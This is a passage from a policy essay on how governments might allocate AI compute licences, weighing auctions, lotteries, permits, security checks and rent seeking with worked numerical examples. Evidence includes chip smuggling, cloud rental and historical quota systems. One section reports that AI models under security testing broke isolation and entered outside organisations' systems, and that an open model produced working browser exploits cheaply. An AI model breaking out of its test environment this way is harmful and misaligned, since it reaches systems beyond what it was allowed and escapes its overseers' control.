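BIS now rejects part of that argument because it reads its 2023 rule as having always covered some rentals. The National Law Review describes this position as retroactive. BIS's reading doesn't cover the Thai operator if its Chinese customer didn't buy the chips, because that customer uses only 20% of the compute and the limit is 50%. If the customer used 70%, years of past use could count against the operator instead of in its favour. BIS says companies that violated the 2023 rule should report themselves, so such an operator would be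 asking for a licence from an agency that may already consider its business unlawful.

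## The case for selling licences or drawing lots

Any firm can claim that it would make very good use of another thousand chips. If an authority sells licences to the highest bidders, firms have to back such claims with money. In the four-firm example, C could get more compute under the proportional rule by exaggerating its needs, but at an auction it would have to pay for units it couldn't use.

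### An auction of 100 units

Suppose the authority raises the price of a unit in small steps and asks each firm how much it would buy. At a price near zero, the four firms want 240 units. B drops out above 3, which leaves demand at 180. A drops out above 5, leaving C with 60 units and D with 40, which together equal the cap. Any price between 5 and 6 gives the same result, because D will pay up to 6. The total value is 720, the highest possible under the cap.

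At a price of 5.5, the public receives 550 of that value, C keeps 150 and D keeps 20. If the authority had divided the licences by past use and allowed free resale, C and D would have ended up with the same units at the same price, but their 550 would have gone to A and B. A government could spend the auction revenue on inspectors or tax cuts. An auction also avoids the losses from costly resale, because it sells the licences directly to C and D.

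Officials running an auction can do few favours for firms, because no firm can win a larger share by persuading them that it deserves one. Firms would still have reason to lobby over the size of the cap and who may bid.

The authority can also use the price to judge whether its cap is too tight. A would pay 5 for a 101st unit, so the cap is too tight if that unit would do less than 5 of harm. The U.S. Department of Justice made a related argument that officials may expand a crowded airport at a cost the benefits don't justify if the existing slots don't go to their best uses.

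In practice the price may be only a rough guide. New Zealand auctioned import quota licences in the 1980s, and *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) compared the auction prices with later resale prices. The two didn't fit the relationship that the paper's model predicted. Either the auction prices understated what the quotas were worth, or the resale prices overstated it.

The public may also fail to collect the scarcity rent if one company makes nearly all the chips. Suppose the values in the example are what each firm has left after paying for its chips. If the chipmaker raised its price by 5.5 per unit, C and D would still get the compute but would pay almost nothing for licences, and the 550 would go to the chipmaker. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (1988), a study of import quotas where sellers have market power, concludes that such quotas are unlikely to beat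 free trade even if officials set them optimally and auction the licences. A percentage charge on the sale, like the 25% the American government takes on some chip sales, would recover part of the money.

### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

The largest proposed auction of compute is probably the one in "Plan A", the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors. The non-profit is known for an earlier forecast, AI 2027, but it recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

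The participating countries set the caps by agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in robots and compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, give the limit as one doubling a year. After five years, the first limit would allow about 1,000 times the starting quantity and the second 32 times.

Either way, the plan allows a great deal of compute. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. That much compute is about 100,000 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland buy over three years.

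Within those caps, companies buy their permits on the market. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the central rule that permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". Most of the money goes to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*.

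The review puts the price of a robot permit at about $200,000 and the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032. These figures are roughly consistent. Paying 270 million adults $45,000 each would cost about $12 trillion. If the number of robots grew from 20 million to 80 million that year, selling permits for the new ones would raise the same amount, even without revenue from compute permits. But $12 trillion is more than a third of what the American economy now produces in a year, so the dividend depends on the scenario's assumption of explosive growth.

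Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. A small group still owns the chips and robots, and everyone else receives part of the income from them. The scheme is harder to evade than an ordinary tax because a company has to buy its permits before it builds.

To check compliance, governments would restrict AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and monitor these much as they monitor data centres. Ordinary devices would matter less, because nobody could secretly link enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that this would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

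According to the LessWrong review, dividing the total among countries would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. Governments would have to settle this argument about prior use before any company could bid. They would also need to agree on what counts as a robot. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes over banned uses of compute, short of the countries destroying each other's compute.

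The permit rule that Growiec and colleagues quote has no eligibility test for bidders. Plan A relies instead on controlling what companies do with their compute. Under the plan, regulators ban the most dangerous research, and companies have to publish their algorithms so that outsiders can check them.

Séb Krier, a policy researcher, objected that Plan A "creates state-administered scarcity rents" and gives the state too much power. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project team answered that the plan would spread power among more companies and countries, and that the American government can already block a model or take control of a company.

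This answers the worry about central planning better than the worry about rents. A government that depends on permit revenue has a reason to choose whichever cap raises the most money. In the four-firm example, selling 100 units brings in at most 600. Selling 180 units at 5 each would bring in 900, so a government short of money might nearly double the cap, whatever harm the extra 80 units did. Voters who receive a dividend might support the larger cap. In *Spectrum Auctions*, Noam made a similar complaint about selling radio frequencies and wanted a system not driven by "the revenue needs of government". Plan A would be safer if the people who set the cap had no say over how to spend the proceeds.

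### Free permits for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give permits away, so the public would collect none of the scarcity rent. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they fear that companies would move abroad if they had to buy permits.

Their scheme covers only inference, which means running a finished model for customers. They exclude training because they think a cap on all computation would damage research. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without using a permit.

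A governing body would calculate each large company's permits with a formula much like the EU's for free carbon allowances:

permits = operations × benchmark × assistance factor

The operations are the calculations that the company's models perform. The benchmark is the electric power that each operation should need. The assistance factor is 1 unless the governing body wants to favour or penalise a company. If a company performs 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 10 permits per unit, it receives 1,000 permits. If its chips use half as much power as the benchmark, it needs only 500 and can sell the rest or save them for a later year.

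Despite the paper's title, this formula doesn't fix the total number of permits. If every company doubles its computation, the governing body must issue twice as many permits unless it lowers the benchmark or the assistance factors. The benchmark limits power per operation, so companies with better chips can keep performing more operations.

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that permits would reduce computation. They assume that a model's errors fall as 1/x^k, where x is the number of operations and k sets how quickly errors fall. Each operation costs *a*, and companies can buy or sell the permit for one operation at price *b*. Without permits, the company's best choice is:

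x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits, it becomes:

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and both prices are 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1, because each operation uses a permit that the company could have sold. The company's free allocation appears in neither formula, so, as in Coase's argument, it affects how rich the company is but not how much it computes.

However, the proof covers a single year and treats the free allocation as fixed. Bornstein and Bedi suggest measuring operations as the EU measures output, with a rolling two-year average. A company exactly at the benchmark would then get back, in later years, every permit it used for extra computation, so it would have little reason to cut back. A company twice as efficient as the benchmark would get back two permits for each one it used. It could profit from running pointless jobs, like the two firms in the earlier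 example of updating.

Bornstein and Bedi do not specify who the governing body would be, where it would set the benchmark or how it would verify what companies report. The body would also have to distinguish inference from training, which is difficult because developers often train a model by having it generate millions of answers and rewarding the good ones.

### When the highest bidder is not the best user

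Firms bid for compute based on what they can earn from it, without counting its effects on everyone else. Borenstein (1988), in *On the Efficiency of Competitive Markets for Operating Licenses*, showed that selling licences, auctioning them or allowing resale does not in general lead to the most socially valuable uses, and that the loss in social value can be large. He applied the argument to airport slots and broadcasting.

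In the four-firm example, suppose A publishes medical research worth another 4 per unit of compute to people who pay nothing for it. A's compute is then worth 9 per unit to society, but A still bids only 5. The best division gives A 80 units and C 20, for a total value of 880, but C and D win the auction, for a total of 720. The authority could give A a subsidy of 4 per unit to bid with, but officials would then again be judging whose work deserves support.

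A firm may also bid to keep a rival out. Suppose an AI company earns 10 as the only seller in its market, but would earn 4 if a competitor also got a licence. The competitor would also earn 4, so it would bid at most 4. The existing company would lose 6 if the competitor entered, so it can outbid the competitor and leave the licence unused. Its customers then pay more and have a worse choice of products.

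The danger is greatest when one licence decides whether a firm can compete at all. McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, found that standard auctions of the right to compete tend to be inefficient, but that small firms tend to win auctions for capacity when firms compete by choosing how much to produce. A place on a list of approved model users may be more like a right to compete, while a few thousand extra chips are more like capacity.

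An authority could limit how much each bidder may hold. With a limit of 50 units in the example, C would get 50, D 40 and A 10, for a total value of 690. Having a third competitor might be worth the loss of 30 in value. *Competitive Effects of Exchanges or Sales of Airport Landing Slots* (2017) found that moving slots from larger to smaller holders usually benefits passengers and society, but that the reverse can be true when each route has high fixed costs. Training a frontier model has enormous fixed costs, so too low a limit could leave every bidder without enough compute to train one.

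Selling licences may not get them to those who need them most, because some buyers have less money. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (Weitzman, 1977) compares selling a scarce good with rationing it. Prices do better when people's needs differ widely or their incomes are fairly equal, while rationing does better when needs are similar and incomes are unequal.

The firms in the example have very different needs, since the value of a unit ranges from 3 to 8. Even if C could raise only 200, it would buy 40 units at a price of 5, D would buy 40 and A would buy the other 20. The total value would be 660, well above the 542 from proportional shares. Weitzman's condition for rationing fits a group of public hospitals better. If each wants a similar amount of access to a model but one has ten times the budget of the others, an auction would mostly allocate access to the richest hospital.

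Companies can often borrow for a project that will pay for itself, so unequal wealth matters less among them than among hospitals, universities and charities. An authority could sell most of the licences and reserve some for these users.

### Checking security before taking bids

A high bid is no evidence that the bidder is safe. Criminals who expect to steal $50 million with a hacking model could outbid most of the people trying to stop them. In the example, D wins 40 units although it fails the security standard. If security matters, the authority has to check each firm's security before the auction and admit only the firms that pass.

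With only A and C bidding, C takes 60 units and A takes the other 40, for a total value of 680. The price is 5, because A won't pay more. Compared with the open auction, the check moves 40 units from D to A and loses 1 of value on each, so it is worthwhile if a unit held by D would do at least 1 more harm than a unit held by A.

The check also makes it easier for bidders to keep the price down. If A asks for only 40 units instead of the 80 it wants, A and C together ask for exactly 100, and the price doesn't rise. A gets the same 40 units for almost nothing, and the public loses its 500. The authority can prevent this by setting a minimum price, but it would have to guess what the compute is worth. This problem is likely to be common in AI, because few companies could both afford a frontier cluster and pass a strict security test.

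A company that passes a check before the auction may still behave badly afterwards. Neeman and Orosel (2004), in *Contestable Licensing*, studied a system in which a company holds an exclusive licence until another offers to pay more, while a regulator oversees quality. They designed it for cases where people can observe quality but can't prove it to a court. Security is often like this, since an inspector may see that a data centre's staff are careless without being able to point to a broken rule. But a developer would be reluctant to start a three-month training run if it could lose its compute to a higher bidder halfway through, so the authority would need to guarantee each licence for a minimum period.

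### Drawing lots

A lottery gives each applicant the same chance of a licence, regardless of money or connections. Once officials have settled who may enter, they have nothing left to decide.

Drawing lots, however, often gives licences to firms that make little use of them. Suppose the authority draws the four firms' names in random order and gives each firm all it wants until the 100 units run out. Averaged over every possible order, the total value is about 543, almost the same as under the proportional rule. Each firm also has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If only A and C may enter, the average is 620, compared with 680 from the auction.

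Unrestricted resale would fix this, since C and D could buy the licences from whoever won them. But it would also attract applicants who have no use for compute. Suppose 16 speculators join the four firms, and the authority draws a name for each unit separately. The speculators can expect to win 80 of the 100 units. If they resell them at 5.5 each, they collect 440 that an auction would have raised for the public.

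Speculators will keep applying until their expected winnings no longer exceed the cost of applying. If an application costs 5, this happens at 110 applicants, who together spend 550 on paperwork, which equals the whole scarcity rent.

Banning resale keeps most speculators away, but the units stay with whoever won them, even if another firm would use them much better. The authority can also allow only one entry per corporate group, or require proof that an applicant has a data centre ready. Each such condition requires officials to make judgements that companies can lobby over. American regulators have used both lotteries and auctions. They turned from hearings to lotteries for some radio licences in 1981 and gained the power to hold auctions in 1993, as Hazlett recounts in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*.

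A lottery works best when applicants have similar needs and can't pass on what they win. For instance, 500 small water companies might pass a developer's checks for access to a hacking model, but the developer might have enough staff to support only 100. Officials would have little basis for choosing among the companies. Speculators would gain nothing by applying, because accounts would not be transferable. After six months, the developer could compare how many flaws the winners and losers had repaired. Since only chance separated the two groups, the difference would be good evidence of how much the model had helped.

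## Does the danger lie in the total quantity or in the particular user?

Auctions and lotteries divide a limited total among licensees, and limiting the total is worthwhile only if the danger grows with it. Standards and lists help only if some users are more dangerous than others. The expected harm from one licensee is roughly the chance that it misuses its compute or model, multiplied by the damage it could do. Choosing licensees carefully lowers the chance of misuse, while a cap reduces the possible damage only if it depends on how much compute the licensee has.

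### What each harm requires

A serious cyberattack may need very little compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At $2 an hour, $1,000 would rent one H100 chip for about three weeks, and no plausible cap would keep that much compute from a determined buyer.

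Suppose 100 users can run such a model, each has a 1% chance of attacking somebody, and an attack causes 500 units of harm. The expected harm is 500 units. Halving everyone's compute doesn't reduce it, because half is still enough for an attack. A check that removes nine in ten of the dangerous users cuts the expected harm to 50. Choosing licensees therefore suits this kind of harm, as long as attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

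At the other extreme, training a rival frontier model requires one organisation to control a very large cluster. A company with 100 chips can't do it, however malicious it is, so the damage stays near zero below that scale. The best instrument is a limit on how much compute any one organisation can combine, counted across its subsidiaries and data centres. A national cap is only a proxy for that limit.

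Mass surveillance needs both a user with access to private messages and enough compute to read them. Suppose a security agency feeds a model 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) a day from each of 100 million people. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 200 billion operations on it, so the job takes 6 × 10^22 operations a day. About 1,800 H100s could do that at 40% of their rated speed. That is a small fraction of the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country, but more than twice the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. A threshold that triggers a check on the user therefore suits this harm better than a country cap.

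Large-scale fraud by AI agents takes both a willing user and a lot of compute. But if the worry about automation is that people will lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones, the choice of user hardly matters, because a thousand respectable companies could cause that together. Vetting these companies would not slow the job losses, but a cap on total compute would.

### Compute at the frontier and in China

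OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The central estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are 1.6 million and 1.2 million. These estimates are based on power capacity, financial filings and studies of data centres, and they have wide margins of error. DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

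These figures cover everything a developer runs, including its services for customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A rival with just enough chips for one big run would struggle to compete because it couldn't do the experiments that show what to train.

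China as a whole had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimate adds up four sources.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
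| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these central estimates, all the Chinese-designed chips together had less computing power than Anthropic was using. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese models need rather than on chip counts, also arrived at about 2.8 million. It acknowledges that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

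The gap looks likely to last. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps only about 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But export controls probably don't fully explain China's shortage. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they might have bought fewer chips anyway.

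This is good evidence that limiting the total can hold back a country's AI industry, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent a particular model from being trained. If China put 100,000 H100-equivalents of its own chips, a ninth of its domestic stock, in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. The shortage limits how many such projects Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve.

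### Smuggled chips

American policy effectively capped China's access to the best chips near zero, but many arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is 13 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary country buy over three years.

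Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China using two methods. The first looked at exports, starting with court cases and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second looked at sales in China, multiplying the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each per year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

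The biggest uncertainty about exports is what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 at a 25% detection rate, about 160,000 at 80%, and 1.3 million at 10%.

Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Errors in customs forms might explain part of the gap. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme that, according to prosecutors, tried to smuggle at least $160 million of chips by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional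 brand. Prosecutors also accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips, but that much larger case has yet to be proved.

Another 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents come from allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia didn't look. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and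 that Nvidia said in December 2025 its own review had found no diversion. If the allegations are false, the total for known cases falls to about 171,000.

Smuggling is as much a failure of selection as of quantity limits, though people usually blame the limits, because most of these chips first went to a buyer that a seller had accepted. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Its Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, although Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. A cap can limit the loss when a check on a buyer fails. If officials had enforced a cap of 50,000 H100s on Malaysia, a front company there could not have diverted 111,000 under ordinary licences.

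### Rented chips

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of American compute. King based the lower figure on reported deals. For the upper figure, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced that to about 9 million. This is all the compute available to rent, so Chinese companies must rent far less. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

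Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which in May described such rentals as legal. The deal is about 45 times the size that now triggers a licence requirement. If BIS enforces its November rule, it could therefore reach much of this rented compute by watching a few large contracts. Rented chips also stay outside China, where the owner can cut off a customer, whereas smuggled chips are hard to recover.

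### Leaks from approved users

A single leaked account may be enough to make a hacking model dangerous. An online group got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, along with information from a data leak at another company. It reportedly built simple websites with the model and attacked nobody. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it was investigating reports of access through a supplier's environment, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, but that statement doesn't confirm that the group got in.

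The risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each of 50 partners gives 20 employees an account, and each account has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 accounts leaks that year is 63%. With 200 partners, it is 98%. Stronger login security and fewer accounts would reduce this risk, but checking the partners' finances or ownership would not.

Harm can also come from a model that an approved user runs in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, after isolation failed (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before, and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case at Anthropic in September. The developers were running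 their own models, so even the strictest list of licensees would have included them, and a national cap would not have helped much either. This harm calls for rules on how licensees isolate the models they test, which an authority could attach to any licence.

### How long exclusion lasts

The head start from a closed list ends once attackers can download a comparable model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

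The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as an Anthropic model from February on short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched one from the previous November. In October, Epoch AI put the hacking gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model. It used a different test, so its estimate isn't evidence that the gap has widened.

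An average may also understate the delay after a big advance. AISI called the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A six-month gap gives the organisations on a list about 26 weeks before attackers catch up. The maintainers in the earlier example, who could repair ten flaws a week, could repair 260 in that time, or about 170 if the gap were four months. They must also get the repairs to users quickly, because the Firefox test showed that a published repair can help an attacker find the flaw. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight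 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A short lag does less damage to a cap on running models. Someone who downloads a model still needs the chips to run a million copies of it, so the cap can keep limiting mass surveillance or fraud. The cap offers little protection against a lone attacker, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

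However, a cap on running models should not rely on TPP alone. Chinese buyers obtained about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. But ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model because of its memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a cap fixed in TPP would have loosened by the same factor.

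### What to measure

The most useful experiment would test one model on the same hacking tasks with different compute budgets. If its success rate stops rising after a few thousand dollars of compute, a cap can do little to prevent cyberattacks, and the choice of user is what matters. If the rate keeps rising as the budget reaches millions of dollars, limiting each user's compute would also help.

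Investigators of serious attacks could also record how the attacker got the model. If most attackers used stolen accounts from approved organisations, regulators should improve account security before changing the length of the licensee list. If most downloaded their models, a closed list of licensees would be giving little protection.

To estimate smuggling, an authority could try to locate a random sample of the chips that companies have sold. If it looked for 10,000 out of 20 million and found 3% missing, that would imply about 600,000 missing chips, give or take 70,000, a far narrower range than Epoch AI's. The real margin would be wider because chips go missing in batches. Some of the missing chips would also be in places other than China.

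Rental should be the easiest to measure, because cloud companies know whom they bill, even if they don't always know who is behind a customer. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would give a figure. Requiring cloud companies to report their large customers and those customers' ultimate parents would remove much of the guesswork from King's range, whose high end is now 13 times its low end.

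## How well do authorities choose licensees?

If the danger comes from particular users, an authority still has to identify them. It may license a dangerous applicant, or reject a safe one that would have made better use of the licence. Choosing licensees is also costly, because firms that expect officials to choose will spend money on getting chosen.

### What firms will spend to win a licence

Economists call this spending rent seeking, which means using real resources to capture an existing gain instead of producing something new. In the four-firm example, the 100 units have a scarcity rent of about 550. If officials give the licences to whoever makes the best case, applicants may spend up to that amount on consultants and trips to the capital. An auction would turn that money into public revenue.

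Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) showed that how firms waste resources competing for import licences depends on how governments allocate them. Some governments allocated licences for materials in proportion to factory capacity, so owners expanded factories that were already partly idle. Others allocated them in proportion to applications, which attracted too many small importers. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, paid bribes or hired officials when they retired. If BIS allocated chips in proportion to data-centre capacity, companies would have a reason to build data centres they couldn't fill.

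In Krueger's model, people keep joining the contest until they earn no more from it, on average, than they could on a farm. Let *M* be the quantity of imports, *p* the importer's margin on each unit, *w* the farm wage, *D* the number of workers needed to distribute the imports, and *R* the number of extra people chasing licences. Then:

w = pM / (D + R)

This rearranges to:

pM − wD = wR

The left side is the total value of the licences, which is the importers' margin minus the cost of the labour they need. The right side is what the people competing for licences would have earned by farming. The two are equal, so the competition uses up the licences' entire value.

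That result assumes that anyone can enter and that applicants don't mind risk. With few applicants, less goes to waste. In a simple contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90%.

Krueger estimated the value of such prizes in two countries. For India in 1964, she put total rents at 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income, of which import licences accounted for about 70%. For Turkey in 1968, she used a sample covering about a tenth of imports. These goods cost 1,443 million lira to import, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that came to about 15% of gross national product.

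These figures measure the value of the prizes. Krueger wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to observe how hard people competed for them. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that her estimate is therefore an upper limit on rent seeking, although the post mistakenly attributes India's 7.3% to Turkey.

The Indian figure also depends heavily on one assumption. Krueger valued import licences at 75% of the imports they covered, while the official committee she relied on had put them at 100% to 500%. At 500%, India's rents would have been about 36% of national income. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, counted controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade, and reached 30–45% of GNP for 1980–81 by assuming that people spent as much seeking the rents as the rents were worth. Indians probably did not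 spend a third of what they produced on seeking permits. Much of the value probably went to people who spent little to get their licences, which is unfair but less wasteful.

Krueger saw that governments can prevent the waste of rent seeking by restricting who may compete, but that they then openly favour one group. A list that is really closed would attract little rent seeking, because outsiders would have nothing to gain by trying to join it. There would be much more if officials might add a persuasive applicant.

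### Chinese textile quotas

The best evidence on whether officials choose the right firms comes from a licensing system that ended on a date everyone knew in advance. Until 1 January 2005, the United States, the European Union and Canada limited imports of many Chinese textiles and clothes, and the Chinese government decided which firms could export under the quotas. Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, used customs records to see which firms took over when the quotas ended.

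Officially, China allocated licences by past performance, so a firm that had used its quota one year could expect a quota the next. But the government often departed from this rule, especially in the 1980s. Firms run by people connected to the army received quotas in return for political support, and got more in 1989 after the army backed the government during the Tiananmen crisis. Selling a quota was illegal, so a more efficient firm couldn't openly buy one from a favoured firm.

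If the quotas had gone to the most productive firms, as they would have in an auction, those firms should have benefited most when the quotas ended. The most productive firms tend to have the lowest prices, and a licence costing $1 per shirt is a heavier burden on a $4 shirt than on a $10 one. The largest existing exporters would then have gained market share in 2005, and the newcomers would have been less efficient firms with higher prices.

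Khandelwal and colleagues compared the same product in different markets to separate the effect of the quotas from other changes in Chinese industry. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, faced a quota in the United States and Canada but not in the EU.

Contrary to the prediction, existing exporters lost 12.2 percentage points of market share to newcomers, compared with exports that had never faced quotas. State-owned firms lost 14.7 points overall, while private Chinese firms gained 9.2 and foreign-owned firms gained 5.5. Most of the newcomers' gain went to firms that already exported other products, so they had known how to export but had lacked the licence. Relative prices, adjusted for quality, also fell by about 17 percentage points, and 68% of that fall came from cheaper newcomers replacing old exporters.

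In a model calibrated to these results, exporters' average productivity was 1.51 under political allocation, 3.43 if the government had auctioned the same quotas, and 4.21 with no quotas. Replacing political allocation with an auction therefore achieves (3.43 − 1.51) / (4.21 − 1.51), or 71%, of the total gain from removing quotas. Applying that share to a rough estimate of the actual gain implies that an auction would have raised exporters' productivity by 15 percentage points without increasing the quantity exported.

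The finding that newcomers displaced state firms is much firmer than the 71% figure. Khandelwal and colleagues had no record of how officials chose, so they gave each firm in the model an imaginary score for political connections, only weakly related to its productivity. Hidden subcontracting could also distort their results, since some "newcomers" may have been making the goods all along for a firm that held the licence. Even if subcontracting tripled the apparent role of newcomers, bad allocation would still explain most of the gain, though the gain would be much smaller.

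### From shirts to chips

The textile quotas had no security purpose, so passing over the most productive textile firms did not improve security. BIS, by contrast, may have a good reason to refuse chips to the firm that would earn most from them. The Chinese government may have had other aims too, such as spreading factories across regions, and Khandelwal and colleagues accept that their results would then measure the productivity lost in pursuing those aims. The productivity lost by selecting AI licensees for security may likewise be justified if the selection does improve security.

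A loss of value isn't justified if officials get no security in return. In the four-firm example, dividing the compute according to past use produces 300 less value than an auction and still gives 40 units to firm B, which fails the security standard.

Most AI licences, like the textile licences, cannot be resold, though for better reasons. In textiles, the ban on resale stopped the market from correcting officials' mistakes, so an authority that bans resale on security grounds needs to choose licensees more carefully than one that allows it.

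However, more than 9,000 firms exported under the textile quotas in 2004, far too many for officials to know well, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Officials can therefore study each AI company closely, but a single mistake could shut out a large part of the industry.

### Three ways of licensing the radio spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, is a rare example of an authority that has allocated similar goods in three different ways. It held comparative hearings until the early 1980s, then drew lots for some licences, and has held auctions since July 1994.

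At a hearing, rival applicants each argued to the FCC that they best met its published criteria. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), a paper by two FCC staff members, describes the resulting spending on lawyers, engineers and lobbying as largely unproductive for society. The criteria could also let tiny differences decide who won. According to a commentary in the trade paper RCR Wireless, one applicant won the cellular licence for Los Angeles because it proposed 24 cells, the areas into which a network divides a city, while its rival proposed 23.

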